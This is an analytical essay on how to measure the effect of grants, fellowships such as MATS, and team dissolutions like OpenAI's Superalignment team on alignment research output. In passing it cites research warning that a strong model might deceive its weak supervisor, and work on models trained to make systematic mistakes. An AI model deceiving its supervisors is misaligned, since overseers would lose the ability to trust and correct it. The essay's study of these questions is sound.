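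The hope of winning a grant might still have encouraged some of this work. OpenAI let applicants link to longer material, so a finished paper could have strengthened an application. There is no evidence that any of these groups applied, but anyone with a list of applicants could check whether those applicants wrote an unusually large share of the early papers.

These groups also had other support. Peter Clark, a co-author of the January paper, received one of Open Philanthropy's 2021–22 grants. The early papers are evidence of what researchers could do without this particular grant, but most of those researchers presumably already had salaries and computers.

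Researchers have continued to work on weak-to-strong generalization. In June 2024 *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) warned that a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor, and theorists published *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) in May 2026 and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) that October. A one-year fellowship awarded in March 2024 would have ended long before either 2026 paper. This suggests that interest didn't depend on the first round of money, although a student drawn into the subfield by a fellowship could still be publishing.

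The grants may well have made the later literature larger, but because of the timing, a before-and-after count would overstate their effect.

### A subfield with no "before"

The elasticity formula doesn't work for weak-to-strong generalization, because there were no papers under that name before December 2023 and zero has no logarithm. An investigator would have to count papers on a broader subject, such as scalable oversight, where a few extra would be harder to notice.

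The research on weak-to-strong generalization was less new than its name. Shin and colleagues trace the practice of using a weaker source to teach a stronger learner back about fifty years, to methods such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident guesses. They tested their theory on both weak-to-strong generalization and an older technique for labelling data cheaply, so a paper like theirs could count as alignment research or as ordinary machine learning.

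Some of the growth may therefore be relabelling, and some of that relabelling might have happened without funding, since researchers also adopt a term when a famous company makes it popular. An investigator could estimate how much of the growth is relabelling by checking how many of the researchers who wrote the follow-ups had already spent years on self-training.

Alignment researchers had also been working on a closely related problem under other funding. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, also from December 2023, trained models to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts and tested whether researchers could still recover the right answers from the models' internal activity. Its listed funders include Stability AI, Open Philanthropy and the computing company CoreWeave. OpenAI's paper similarly aimed to use a weak supervisor to bring out knowledge a strong model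 already had.

Burns, lead author on the weak-to-strong paper, had received alignment funding through Open Philanthropy's 2021 fellowship for doctoral students in AI. The paper's idea, rather than the Fast Grants, might explain later papers, but if the fellowship helped keep Burns in alignment, an earlier grant was partly responsible for that idea.

Which papers to count depends on the question. Suppose the idea led to 30 papers and the Fast Grants led to another 10. Someone deciding whether to repeat the Fast Grants should count the 10. Someone asking what all alignment funding since 2021 achieved should add some share of the 30, but nobody knows how large a share, because Burns was a strong student who might have found other funding and written the same paper.

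### How to separate the money from the idea

Rejected applicants would be the best comparison group, because they had also read the call and probably knew about the weak-to-strong paper. Suppose that over two years the 50 recipients average 0.5 papers each on the subject, while applicants who were narrowly rejected average 0.3. Since nobody had written any before, a before-and-after comparison would put the grants' effect at 25 papers, while a comparison with the rejected applicants would put it at 10. The other 15 would be due to the idea, the publicity and anything else that reached both groups.

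Even the 10 would not measure money alone, because OpenAI also planned to invite recipients to an online discussion group with its researchers and to hold office hours where they could ask for advice. A student new to alignment might gain more from an hour with the inventor of a method than from extra computing time. The discussion group also included other alignment researchers, so some people without a grant probably got the same advice. *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, in The Next Web, reports that in May 2024, two months after decisions were due, OpenAI dissolved the team that ran the programme. Recipients may therefore have had less contact than planned.

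Another test would compare the three subjects OpenAI had prioritized. All were eligible for Fast Grants, but only weak-to-strong generalization came with a new paper and code from OpenAI. If the money mattered most, recipients should have increased their output of papers more than rejected applicants did in all three subjects. Papers on weak-to-strong generalization should have jumped in both groups if the idea mattered most. Interpretability complicates the comparison, however, because a new method had started to spread in that field only three months earlier.

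### What a near-miss comparison would need

A near-miss comparison would require OpenAI to provide the scores or rankings it used, or at least say which rejected proposals came close to being funded. OpenAI would also have to disclose the applicants' names or privately match applicants to their later papers. The success rate was below 2 per cent, so most rejected applicants were probably far from the cutoff. Including all 2,650 of them would bring back the differences in ability that the comparison is meant to remove.

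The programme is also very small for this purpose. Suppose that applicants write an average of three alignment papers over two years, with a standard deviation of three. Comparing 50 recipients with 50 near misses gives a standard error of

√(3²/50 + 3²/50) = 0.6 papers

The grant would have to add about 1.7 papers per person, or 2.8 times the standard error, to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect. This is more than half the average output. Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant about eight times as large added only one paper in five years. Including 200 rejected applicants would reduce the detectable effect to 1.3 papers, but many of those applicants would be further from the funding line.

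The effect would be even harder to detect if applicants who narrowly missed a grant found other money. If half of them won a similar grant elsewhere, the difference between winners and near misses would be about half the effect of having a grant rather than none.

The UK's Alignment Project, whose announcement was cited earlier, would allow a better near-miss comparison. In the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers examined every shortlisted proposal in depth, so the 41 unsuccessful ones can serve as a comparison group. On the same assumptions as before, this comparison could also detect an effect of about 1.7 papers.

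UK AISI also helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Since all of them received this help, comparing those who were funded with those who weren't would come closer to measuring the effect of the money than the same comparison in OpenAI's programme. It wouldn't measure any benefit of the help itself.

A near-miss comparison also would not show whether a call had brought new people into alignment, since everyone in it had applied. OpenAI received 2,700 proposals, which suggests that many people were willing to try, even though Myers found that scientists are expensive to redirect. But some applicants may already have been alignment researchers, and others may have been describing existing projects in OpenAI's terms. It would be more useful to compare how many rejected newcomers and how many funded newcomers later published on alignment.

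### Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants

In 2021–22, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for projects that used deep learning systems to make progress on alignment. The grant page lists 23 researchers, grouped by subject, and a total of $15,700,072. Five are under interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. Seven are under improving human feedback, eight under truthful and honest AI, two under measuring and forecasting risks, and one under another subject.

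The page does not list how much each researcher received. If the money was split equally among the 23, the five interpretability researchers would have received about $3.4 million in total. The real figure could be quite different, because grants of this kind vary in size and the page may not list every recipient.

Several of the five were already well known for related work. Bau, for example, had co-written a 2017 paper on what individual units in image-recognition networks respond to. In February 2022 he and his co-authors published a much-cited paper on finding and changing facts stored in GPT models. That paper came out so early that they had probably done most of the work before money from the call could have reached them. Open Philanthropy seems to have backed someone who was already moving from images to language models, though a before-and-after comparison would date that move to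 about the time of the call.

Five laboratories are unlikely to account for much of the subfield's growth. Even if each had published ten more conference papers in 2025 because of its grant, which would be remarkable, those papers would make up only about an eighth of the rise in Silva's count since 2020. The grants could have had a larger indirect effect through students who later started their own groups, but measuring that would require following those students for years.

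Comparing the interpretability researchers with those working on truthful AI and human feedback, who received money from the same funder in the same round, could help an investigator estimate how much had changed for reasons other than the grant. If the interpretability researchers' output grew much faster, a difference in grant size might be one reason, but developments within interpretability would be a more likely one. This comparison could not measure the effect of the grants, since everyone in it received one.

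### What else changed in interpretability

Interpretability researchers need to see inside a model. Between 2021 and 2025, developers released many more capable language models with open weights, the numbers inside a model that anyone could then download. The nonprofit EleutherAI built one family, Pythia, specifically for researchers studying how models change during training. These releases increased the resources of laboratories with and without grants, and a study that measured resources only in dollars would miss that increase.

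The main new method was the sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activity from a few features chosen from a very large set. Researchers can then look at the text that activates each feature. Some features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as a programming language.

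*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* helped to popularise this method in September 2023. According to its acknowledgements, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS (a training programme for alignment researchers) each supported a different author, OpenAI provided credits for using its models, and CoreWeave provided computing power. If separate evaluations of these five supporters each counted the paper in full, it would be counted five times. The acknowledgements don't show which of this support was necessary.

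Company teams were growing as well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI's Superalignment team thanked Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, for discussions. The acknowledgments in the 2023 paper list OpenAI's interpretability researchers for the same reason. Because the two groups were learning from each other, company teams would make a poor comparison group for grant-funded researchers.

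The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also drew public attention to language models and gave students who wanted to work on them a new reason to study how they functioned. Some of the students who joined Bau's or Grosse's laboratories might have come without any alignment grant. The attention affected every subfield, but probably not equally, because a newcomer could download an open model and start on interpretability much more easily than on agent foundations.

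*SAEBench* (2025) also changed checkability by giving researchers a standard set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders. Before then, someone who proposed a better version could choose tests that favoured it. The project was part of MATS and had a grant from Open Philanthropy and computing support from the company Lambda. If the tests made later research more productive, someone studying the funding would count that as an effect of resources, but a supporter of the checkability view could fairly cite it as evidence too.

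An investigator could partly separate the effects of funding and better checking by looking at when the benchmark came out and who used it. Anyone could use the benchmark once it was public, so a general rise in reliable results after March 2025 would point to better checking. If the improvement came mostly from teams with new grants, money would be the more likely cause. Because the benchmark covered only one method, research on other interpretability methods could serve as a comparison group, though researchers were moving between methods.

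### The later calls

Open Philanthropy issued a larger call for proposals in early 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety and listed 21 research areas, several of them in interpretability. It is too early to judge the results because many recipients will have spent much of 2025 hiring.

The call was also only part of the foundation's spending. According to Manifund, the foundation committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025. Even if that total included the call's whole $40 million, the call would be only about a ninth of it. A researcher who got no money from the call could still have benefited from another of the foundation's grants. Training programmes, shared offices and grants to nonprofits would reach many of the people an investigator might want as a comparison group.

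Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, followed with a call for interpretability research in 2026. Manifund estimates that Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025, across 27 grants, and expects it to give $20 million in 2026. Researchers funded by the new call may not have results yet. Eric Schmidt backed both programmes, so some of these researchers may also have held a Fast Grant. An investigator would need to check for earlier awards before treating a 2026 recipient as newly funded.

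## What can the growth of MATS and similar training programmes show?

Money does little for a subfield that can't find anyone to hire, so the effect of adding researchers needs a separate test. MATS, a fellowship for people entering AI safety research, took 31 fellows in summer 2022 and 120 in summer 2026. That growth could have shown how much research extra people produce if it had been sudden and unrelated to any subfield's prospects, but most of it was gradual and related to those prospects.

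### How MATS trains people

MATS pairs each fellow with one or more senior researchers for 10 to 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. Mentors spend at least an hour a week with each fellow, and MATS research managers help to plan projects and get stalled ones moving again. In autumn 2026 MATS gave each fellow $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget for technical projects to as much as $16,000.

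Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS grants to about four in five applicants. After the summer 2025 programme, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 fellows were continuing, so most of the cohort received something closer to a year's funding than a short course.

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows. For the summer 2026 cohort, a language model screened out the weakest applicants and scored the rest. The best then applied to streams, each led by one or more mentors, who ranked the applicants they wanted. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied, 126 received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list.

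Most of the figures below come from MATS's pages *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2023*, *Winter 2024*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. For the two cohorts from summer 2024 to early 2025, MATS (2025) gives only a range. The winter 2026 figure is the number of fellows in a publication tracker, so the cohort may have been larger.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | No breakdown |
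| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | No breakdown |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | About a third evaluations, a fifth interpretability |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | Interpretability in 52% of presentations |
| Summer 2024 | 80–90 | Not given | No breakdown |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80–90 | Not given | Oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, governance, agency |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | Same five tracks |
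| Winter 2026 | At least 87 | Not given | No breakdown |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | Empirical, theory, policy, technical governance, computing infrastructure |

The number of MATS mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows, from one mentor for every four or five fellows to nearly one per fellow. Some mentors share fellows, so this ratio doesn't mean that each fellow has their own mentor. A mentor can quickly tell a beginner whether a result is any good, so part of any benefit from MATS might come from better checking rather than from more people.

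### Why most of the growth was not a shock

MATS's summer cohort grew by about 40 per cent a year on average between 2022 and 2026. The field grew faster. Silva's count of safety papers rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while the cohort grew from 60 fellows to 98, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate MATS's effect.

The size of a cohort also depends on what people think of the research. MATS says the number of fellows it can support depends on its funding, which depends partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors. It picks mentors partly by how much it expects their work to reduce risk from AI. Trainees, like grants, therefore tend to go to subfields that already look promising.

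MATS's growth in interpretability, for example, was partly a response to progress that an earlier cohort had helped to make. If the shares in the table apply to fellows, the number working on interpretability rose from about 12 in summer 2023 to about 33 the following winter, which looks like a large shock with a clear date. But the September 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders appeared between the two cohorts, and its lead author had been a MATS fellow that summer.

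A lack of applicants never constrained MATS. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for summer 2024, 878 for the next cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026. It is less clear whether a lack of mentors did. MATS has described mentors' time as its main limit, but 87 people applied to mentor in winter 2024–25. Together they wanted 223 fellows, and MATS had room for about 80 fellows.

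### Changes with a date

The most useful shock in MATS's history came in winter 2023–24. MATS was short of money, and it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour because alumni had said they would have come for less. MATS estimates that the saving paid for about 18 more fellows. Without them the cohort would have had about 45 people, so the cut made it 40 per cent larger. The table doesn't show this increase because the total was almost the same as the summer before.

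The pay cut was unrelated to the prospects of any subfield. MATS also allotted places according to how much it thought each mentor would gain from one more fellow. If it kept records of those judgments, an investigator could work out which mentors would have had fewer fellows at the old rate and compare their later output with that of the others. However, these would be the mentors MATS thought needed an extra fellow least, and 18 people is a small sample. Lower pay may also have changed who applied, though MATS had heard of only one person who was put off by it.

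After that winter, MATS decided that interpretability took up too much of the programme. For winter 2024–25, it accepted a smaller share of mentor applicants who worked on interpretability than of those who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control. A funding shift meant to balance a portfolio is better evidence than one meant to back whatever is about to succeed. However, MATS also relied on advisers' ratings of each mentor, which presumably reflected what the advisers expected of the research.

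Other changes are harder to use as tests. In September 2023 MATS's leaders co-founded an office, the London Initiative for Safe AI. The next year MATS increased its extension group from 26 fellows to 36, across London, Berkeley and remote work. But the London office also houses other safety researchers, who would account for part of any growth in research there. Three streams dropped out before or during the summer 2026 programme (MATS, 2026). If the mentors left for personal reasons, the loss would be close to random, but three streams are too few to measure its effect.

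The sharpest change came when MATS ran its first autumn cohort, from September to December 2026, and moved from two programmes a year to three. If cohorts stay the same size, this raises the annual intake by half. Some of the new places are in biosecurity and field-building, tracks MATS had not offered before, so the increase in alignment researchers will be smaller.

### What alumni went on to do

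In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those eligible. Of those who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or the control of AI systems, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently.

Alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply to the survey. From the survey alone, we can tell only that the share of alumni working on alignment was between 36 per cent, if no non-respondents worked on it, and 90 per cent, if all of them did.

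MATS also asked about research, and 68 per cent had published something on alignment during or after the programme, most commonly a post on the forum LessWrong. 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though someone who thought there was a one-in-four chance of that could reasonably have answered "possibly". Only 8 per cent said that MATS had made the publication much better.

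A second survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that they came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper limit on its effect. The employment figures also look unreliable, because they place 94 per cent of one group of 18 at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at leading AI companies, which is possible only if nearly everyone was counted in both categories.

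The same survey asked how MATS had helped. Respondents mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times and professional connections 24 times. (MATS's commentary ranks the CV and connections above skills, which doesn't match these numbers.) The difference between gaining skills and improving a CV matters for a subfield's output, because a more skilled fellow can do research that nobody would otherwise have done, while a fellow with a better CV may just get a job that would have gone to someone equally good.

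MATS's headline figures also don't show what would have happened without the programme. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it said that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked in AI safety. It now puts the figure at 75 per cent for those who attended before 2026, and reports more than 215 publications. But some of those alumni were already in the field when they applied, and many of the publications had other authors who would have written them anyway. For example, a well-known 2023 paper on reading and steering a model's internal activity has 21 authors, two of them MATS fellows.

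Employment and publication figures cover people whom mentors picked for their promise. Someone good enough to beat several hundred other applicants would probably have done well without MATS.

### Does a longer stay produce more research?

MATS also tracks each fellow's publications, and its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* separates fellows who took the extension from those who did only the main programme. The table gives the share of fellows with at least one publication by about May 2026.

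| Cohort | Main programme only | Extension as well |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Across all four cohorts, 75 per cent of fellows with an extension had published, against 59 per cent of those without. The extra months of funding probably explain some of the gap. But MATS awards extensions based on mentors' evaluations and the proposed research, so the fellows who stay are more likely to have a project that works. Others leave for jobs where they may publish less. The gap is therefore probably larger than the effect of an extension.

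Mentors' ratings of participants provide a rough check on whether MATS ran out of good people as it grew. Across the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. That is mildly reassuring, but each cohort had a different set of mentors with no common standard, and the programme didn't grow much over that period. The ratings don't yet show whether quality held up in the jump to 120.

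### Where the trainees come from

A training programme adds to a subfield only if its fellows would otherwise have done something else. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows what they would have done without the programme. The most common answer, at 24 per cent, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13 per cent would have done alignment research with a mentor. A further 21 per cent expected to work at a technology company outside alignment, and 13 per cent expected to take classes.

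So about 23 of the 63 fellows would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway. If three-quarters of the cohort stayed in the field, in line with MATS's figure for all alumni, that would be 47 people. If the 23 would have stayed without MATS, the programme added about 24 researchers, half the simple count. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 23 might have given up without a mentor or a salary, or lower, because some students taking classes would have entered the field a year later anyway.

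Trainees can also move between subfields. One alumnus told MATS that they would probably have done some agent foundations work without the programme. If another subfield gained that person's time, comparing it with agent foundations would count the move twice, once as a gain and once as a loss.

Mentoring also takes up the scarce time of experienced researchers. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95 per cent of mentors said that taking on one more fellow would slow down their own projects. Some also said that fellows helped with those projects, so the net loss is unclear.

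Suppose, for example, that 20 fellows join a subfield of 100 researchers and its output rises by 5 per cent. If all 20 are counted as additional, the workforce grows by 20 per cent and the elasticity is ln 1.05 divided by ln 1.2, or 0.27. But if 8 of the fellows would have worked in the subfield anyway and mentoring takes up the time of 2 full-time researchers, the net increase is 10 per cent and the elasticity is 0.51. Ignoring these two effects would therefore roughly halve the estimated elasticity.

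The lower figure may still be the right one for a funder, though, because a grant to MATS pays for all 20 places, including the 8 that changed nothing.

MATS can also grow faster than the funding for its graduates. During the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows became less worried about most obstacles to a career in alignment, such as finding a mentor, but more worried about funding. If trained people can't get salaries, training more of them will have little effect on research output, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the subfield already had enough researchers.

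### Applicants on either side of the line

A near-miss comparison would address several of these problems, and MATS has unusually good records for making one. However, its scoring system is nearly useless for this purpose.

In summer 2026, MATS used the scores to decide who could apply to individual streams, though it also let some lower scorers through by special routes, for example because a stream had recommended them. People just above the cutoff had almost no chance of a place. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that the streams ranked roughly none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had passed the cutoff in the normal way. Scoring just above it therefore hardly changed an applicant's chances, so comparing people on either side would reveal nothing about the programme.

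The scores do not clearly separate applicants at later stages either. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the applicants for empirical research who passed the first cutoff into ten groups by score. Streams ranked 30 per cent of the third-lowest group, 2 per cent of the fourth and 28 per cent of the fifth, so mentors were evidently considering things other than the score.

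The waiting list is a better source of evidence. An investigator could compare the last people each stream made offers to with the first people on its waiting list. Within each stream, both groups would have the same mentor's approval, the same subject and similar rankings. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Fast Grants, comparing all 126 people who got offers with all 63 on the waiting list could detect an effect as small as about 1.3 papers per person. Four cohorts of that size could detect an effect of about 0.65 papers.

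Many people on the waiting list will eventually get into MATS, either by taking places that others decline or by reapplying. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that streams ranked 15 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent of newcomers. If 90 per cent of people with offers attend, and 30 per cent of those on the waiting list eventually attend, the smallest detectable effect of attending rises from 0.65 papers to about 1.1. Running three programmes a year will raise it further by giving people more chances to reapply.

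Others will join a different programme. One fellow said that without MATS they would have taken the Astra Fellowship, run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. An investigator would need the participant lists of other fellowships to know what the comparison group had received, though those fellowships don't offer a better test than MATS here.

A useful second measure would be whether people still work on alignment two years later, since this doesn't depend on where they publish. With four cohorts, the comparison could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, not accounting for people on the waiting list who get in later.

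MATS believes that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional people. The founder of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, is a MATS alumnus and has said that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the programme. A comparison of borderline applicants would miss effects like this, because exceptional people are rarely borderline applicants. It would therefore give a poor estimate of MATS's overall impact, but a good estimate of what a larger cohort would add.

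### Mentors on either side of the line

MATS also turns down mentors, and these rejections may be more informative about a subfield. For winter 2024–25, 12 advisers rated the 87 candidate mentors, who received a median of four ratings each. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied. With so few ratings, a mentor who averaged 7.1 is probably no better than one who averaged 6.9.

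Comparing the later output of the two mentors' groups would account for both the papers the fellows wrote and any the mentor didn't write because they were supervising, which a comparison of applicants misses. The sample would again be small, because only a handful of mentors in any cohort will be close to 7, and some of those below it got fellows anyway. MATS had 115 candidates for summer 2025, so pooling several cohorts would help.

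Comparing subfields that gained mentors with those that didn't would give weaker evidence. MATS has changed its categories over the years, so an investigator would first have to re-sort every mentor by subfield. Subfields also differ greatly in size, so ten extra fellows would be hard to notice in interpretability but could transform agent foundations. Even then, a count of conference papers would probably miss most of the agent foundations fellows' work.

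### Allowing for training time

When MATS compiled its publication figures in May 2026, only 12 of the 87 fellows from that winter's cohort had published anything. The number was low because these fellows had had less time to publish, not because the programme had got worse. By MATS's count, they had had about six months, while the summer 2024 cohort had had about two years. A fair comparison would measure each cohort at the same time after it started, for example by the share of fellows with a paper after 18 months.

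Fellows who stay on can publish fairly quickly. About five months after the 2024 extension ended, MATS found that 75 per cent of its fellows had released results in some form, including forum posts and code, and conferences had accepted 57 per cent of those. But a fellow who started in September 2026 and took a full year's extension would finish around the end of 2027, and many of the conference papers would appear in 2028. A count of papers from 2027 would therefore mostly measure work by people who joined before MATS added its third yearly cohort.

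## What happens to the research when a team is dissolved or a funder disappears?

MATS grew partly because funders and mentors liked the research, so its growth is a poor test of what extra people achieve. A loss of funding can be a better test. If a cryptocurrency exchange fails because its founder misused customers' money, its charitable fund fails too, however well the fund's interpretability grants were going. If the researchers who relied on that fund then publish less, their subfield's prospects are probably not the cause. Few of them will have expected the loss, whereas researchers who expect a grant often change their plans before the money arrives.

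A funding shock can test whether resources limit alignment research only if nobody chose who would lose them. A company, however, chooses which team to dissolve, often after a dispute that has already slowed the team's work and driven out some of its members.

### The pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to that amount. The team had a share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request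 for comment.

Nobody seems to have defined the pledge precisely. One source told Kahn it could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the total in the fourth. Suppose the team got 1 per cent in its first year, but an investigator recorded 5 per cent, an even yearly share of the pledge. The investigator would overestimate the team's computing power fivefold. The team's output would then look low for its resources, and a supporter of the checkability view might wrongly take this as evidence that computing power wasn't what limited the research.

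Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. One source disagreed and said the shortage had existed from the start.

If the five are right, November 2023, when the boardroom fight took place, is a more useful date to study than May 2024, when OpenAI dissolved the team. The fight was sudden and probably had little to do with whether scalable oversight was about to make progress. OpenAI's other research teams went through the same crisis without losing their main advocate, so they could serve as a comparison group. An investigator would need OpenAI's quarterly budgets and its records of refused requests, which are not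 public. Former employees may be of little help, because at the time OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of anyone who criticised it. Altman said the company had never enforced this and was changing the paperwork.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs there. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team would become part of broader research efforts.

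Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn describes their plan as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future models safe.

The team's dissolution is a weak test of whether resources limit alignment research. Altman and Brockman favoured research that gives quick feedback, so the team may have lost its computing power partly because its work was hard to check.

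The team was also shrinking before OpenAI dissolved it. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from several teams, who had left OpenAI in the preceding months. An investigator therefore has to decide which level of output to treat as normal. Suppose the team would have published ten papers a year with enough computing power, the shortage cut this to seven, and its former members published three in the year after the dissolution. The fall in log output is 0.85 measured from seven papers and 1.20 from ten. Only the second figure includes the damage done by the shortage, so it has to be compared with a dose that includes the earlier refusals.

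### Where the people and projects went

*OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history on a personal blog, records that Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI by late August, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who all worked on the weak-to-strong paper. The list covers safety researchers from across the company, so it doesn't show what share of the 25 stayed.

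Some projects continued without their leaders. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find mistakes in code written by other models. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded their changes, so they knew what a good criticism should mention. They then ranked several criticisms of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but did so less often when working with a human reviewer.

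The paper came out within two months of the dissolution. It describes itself as joint work by the Superalignment team's scalable oversight group and marks only one of its six authors, Leike, as having left OpenAI. Collecting the data took several months, so most of the work must have been done before the team broke up. The team's paper on scaling up sparse autoencoders had appeared a few weeks earlier, also after the dissolution. Counting papers in summer 2024 would therefore not have revealed a loss.

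These two papers probably aren't typical of what the team had planned. The critic used examples from ChatGPT's training pipeline and found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to finish it. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Those ideas may never have produced anything an outsider could count. If so, the loss looks smaller than it was, and the surviving research makes the team's plans look more practical than they were.

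### Output destroyed, moved or delayed

Suppose a team would have published ten papers in the year after its dissolution. Instead, members who stay at the company publish three, members who leave publish three elsewhere, two papers come out a year late and two never appear. If an investigator counts only the company's papers, output falls by 70 per cent. If the investigator also counts papers by members who left, output falls by 40 per cent in the first year, and only 20 per cent is permanently lost.

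The smaller figures describe the subfield better, but the investigator must then measure resources across the whole subfield too. Researchers who find new jobs also get salaries and computers there. If the new employer gives them more computing power than the old one, dissolving their team could even increase the subfield's resources. Dividing the subfield's small loss of output by the team's whole former budget would produce an elasticity close to zero and make resources look unimportant.

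Leike, for example, continued working on scalable oversight at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Not all of his later papers make up for what OpenAI lost, because Anthropic might otherwise have hired someone else to do similar work. He also couldn't take OpenAI's unpublished code or models with him, so some experiments would have had to start again.

To separate the three outcomes, an investigator could list everyone who was on the team before the first departures and follow each person for two or three years. Projects are harder to trace than people, but OpenAI's old research plans, if it kept them, would show which ideas were abandoned, which reappeared at another company and which OpenAI would have dropped anyway.

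### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor. Neither case helps much in measuring how losing a team affects alignment research, because AGI Readiness worked largely on policy and Mission Alignment had published little research to compare before and after.

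The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had also stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI had not publicly answered the magazine's specific claims when The Next Web covered them. Within hours of the New Yorker story, OpenAI announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, mentoring and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. Someone counting researchers might treat the fellows as replacements for departed staff, but the fellows cannot run experiments that need an unreleased model.

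### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm included the Future Fund, which had started in late February. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June. Of these, 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. One gave $1.5 million to the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell for alignment theory. Another gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit whose research assistant, Elicit, was partly a test of ways to supervise AI reasoning step by step. Many were much smaller, such as $37,500 for one person's safety research, and more than 20 paid university students between $3,000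 and $20,000 for summer study or research, mostly in AI safety.

Fortune reports that the fund had awarded $160 million by September. If AI's share was the same as in June, about $24 million of that was for AI. FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic should be counted separately because FTX bought shares. Anthropic kept the money, and the bankruptcy estate later sold the shares to other investors.

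Some grantees never received money they were counting on after FTX collapsed. PYMNTS (2023), citing Reuters, reports that Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave a PhD at Cambridge when his FTX funding fell through. The research he would have done there is probably lost, though we can't tell from one case how common this was.

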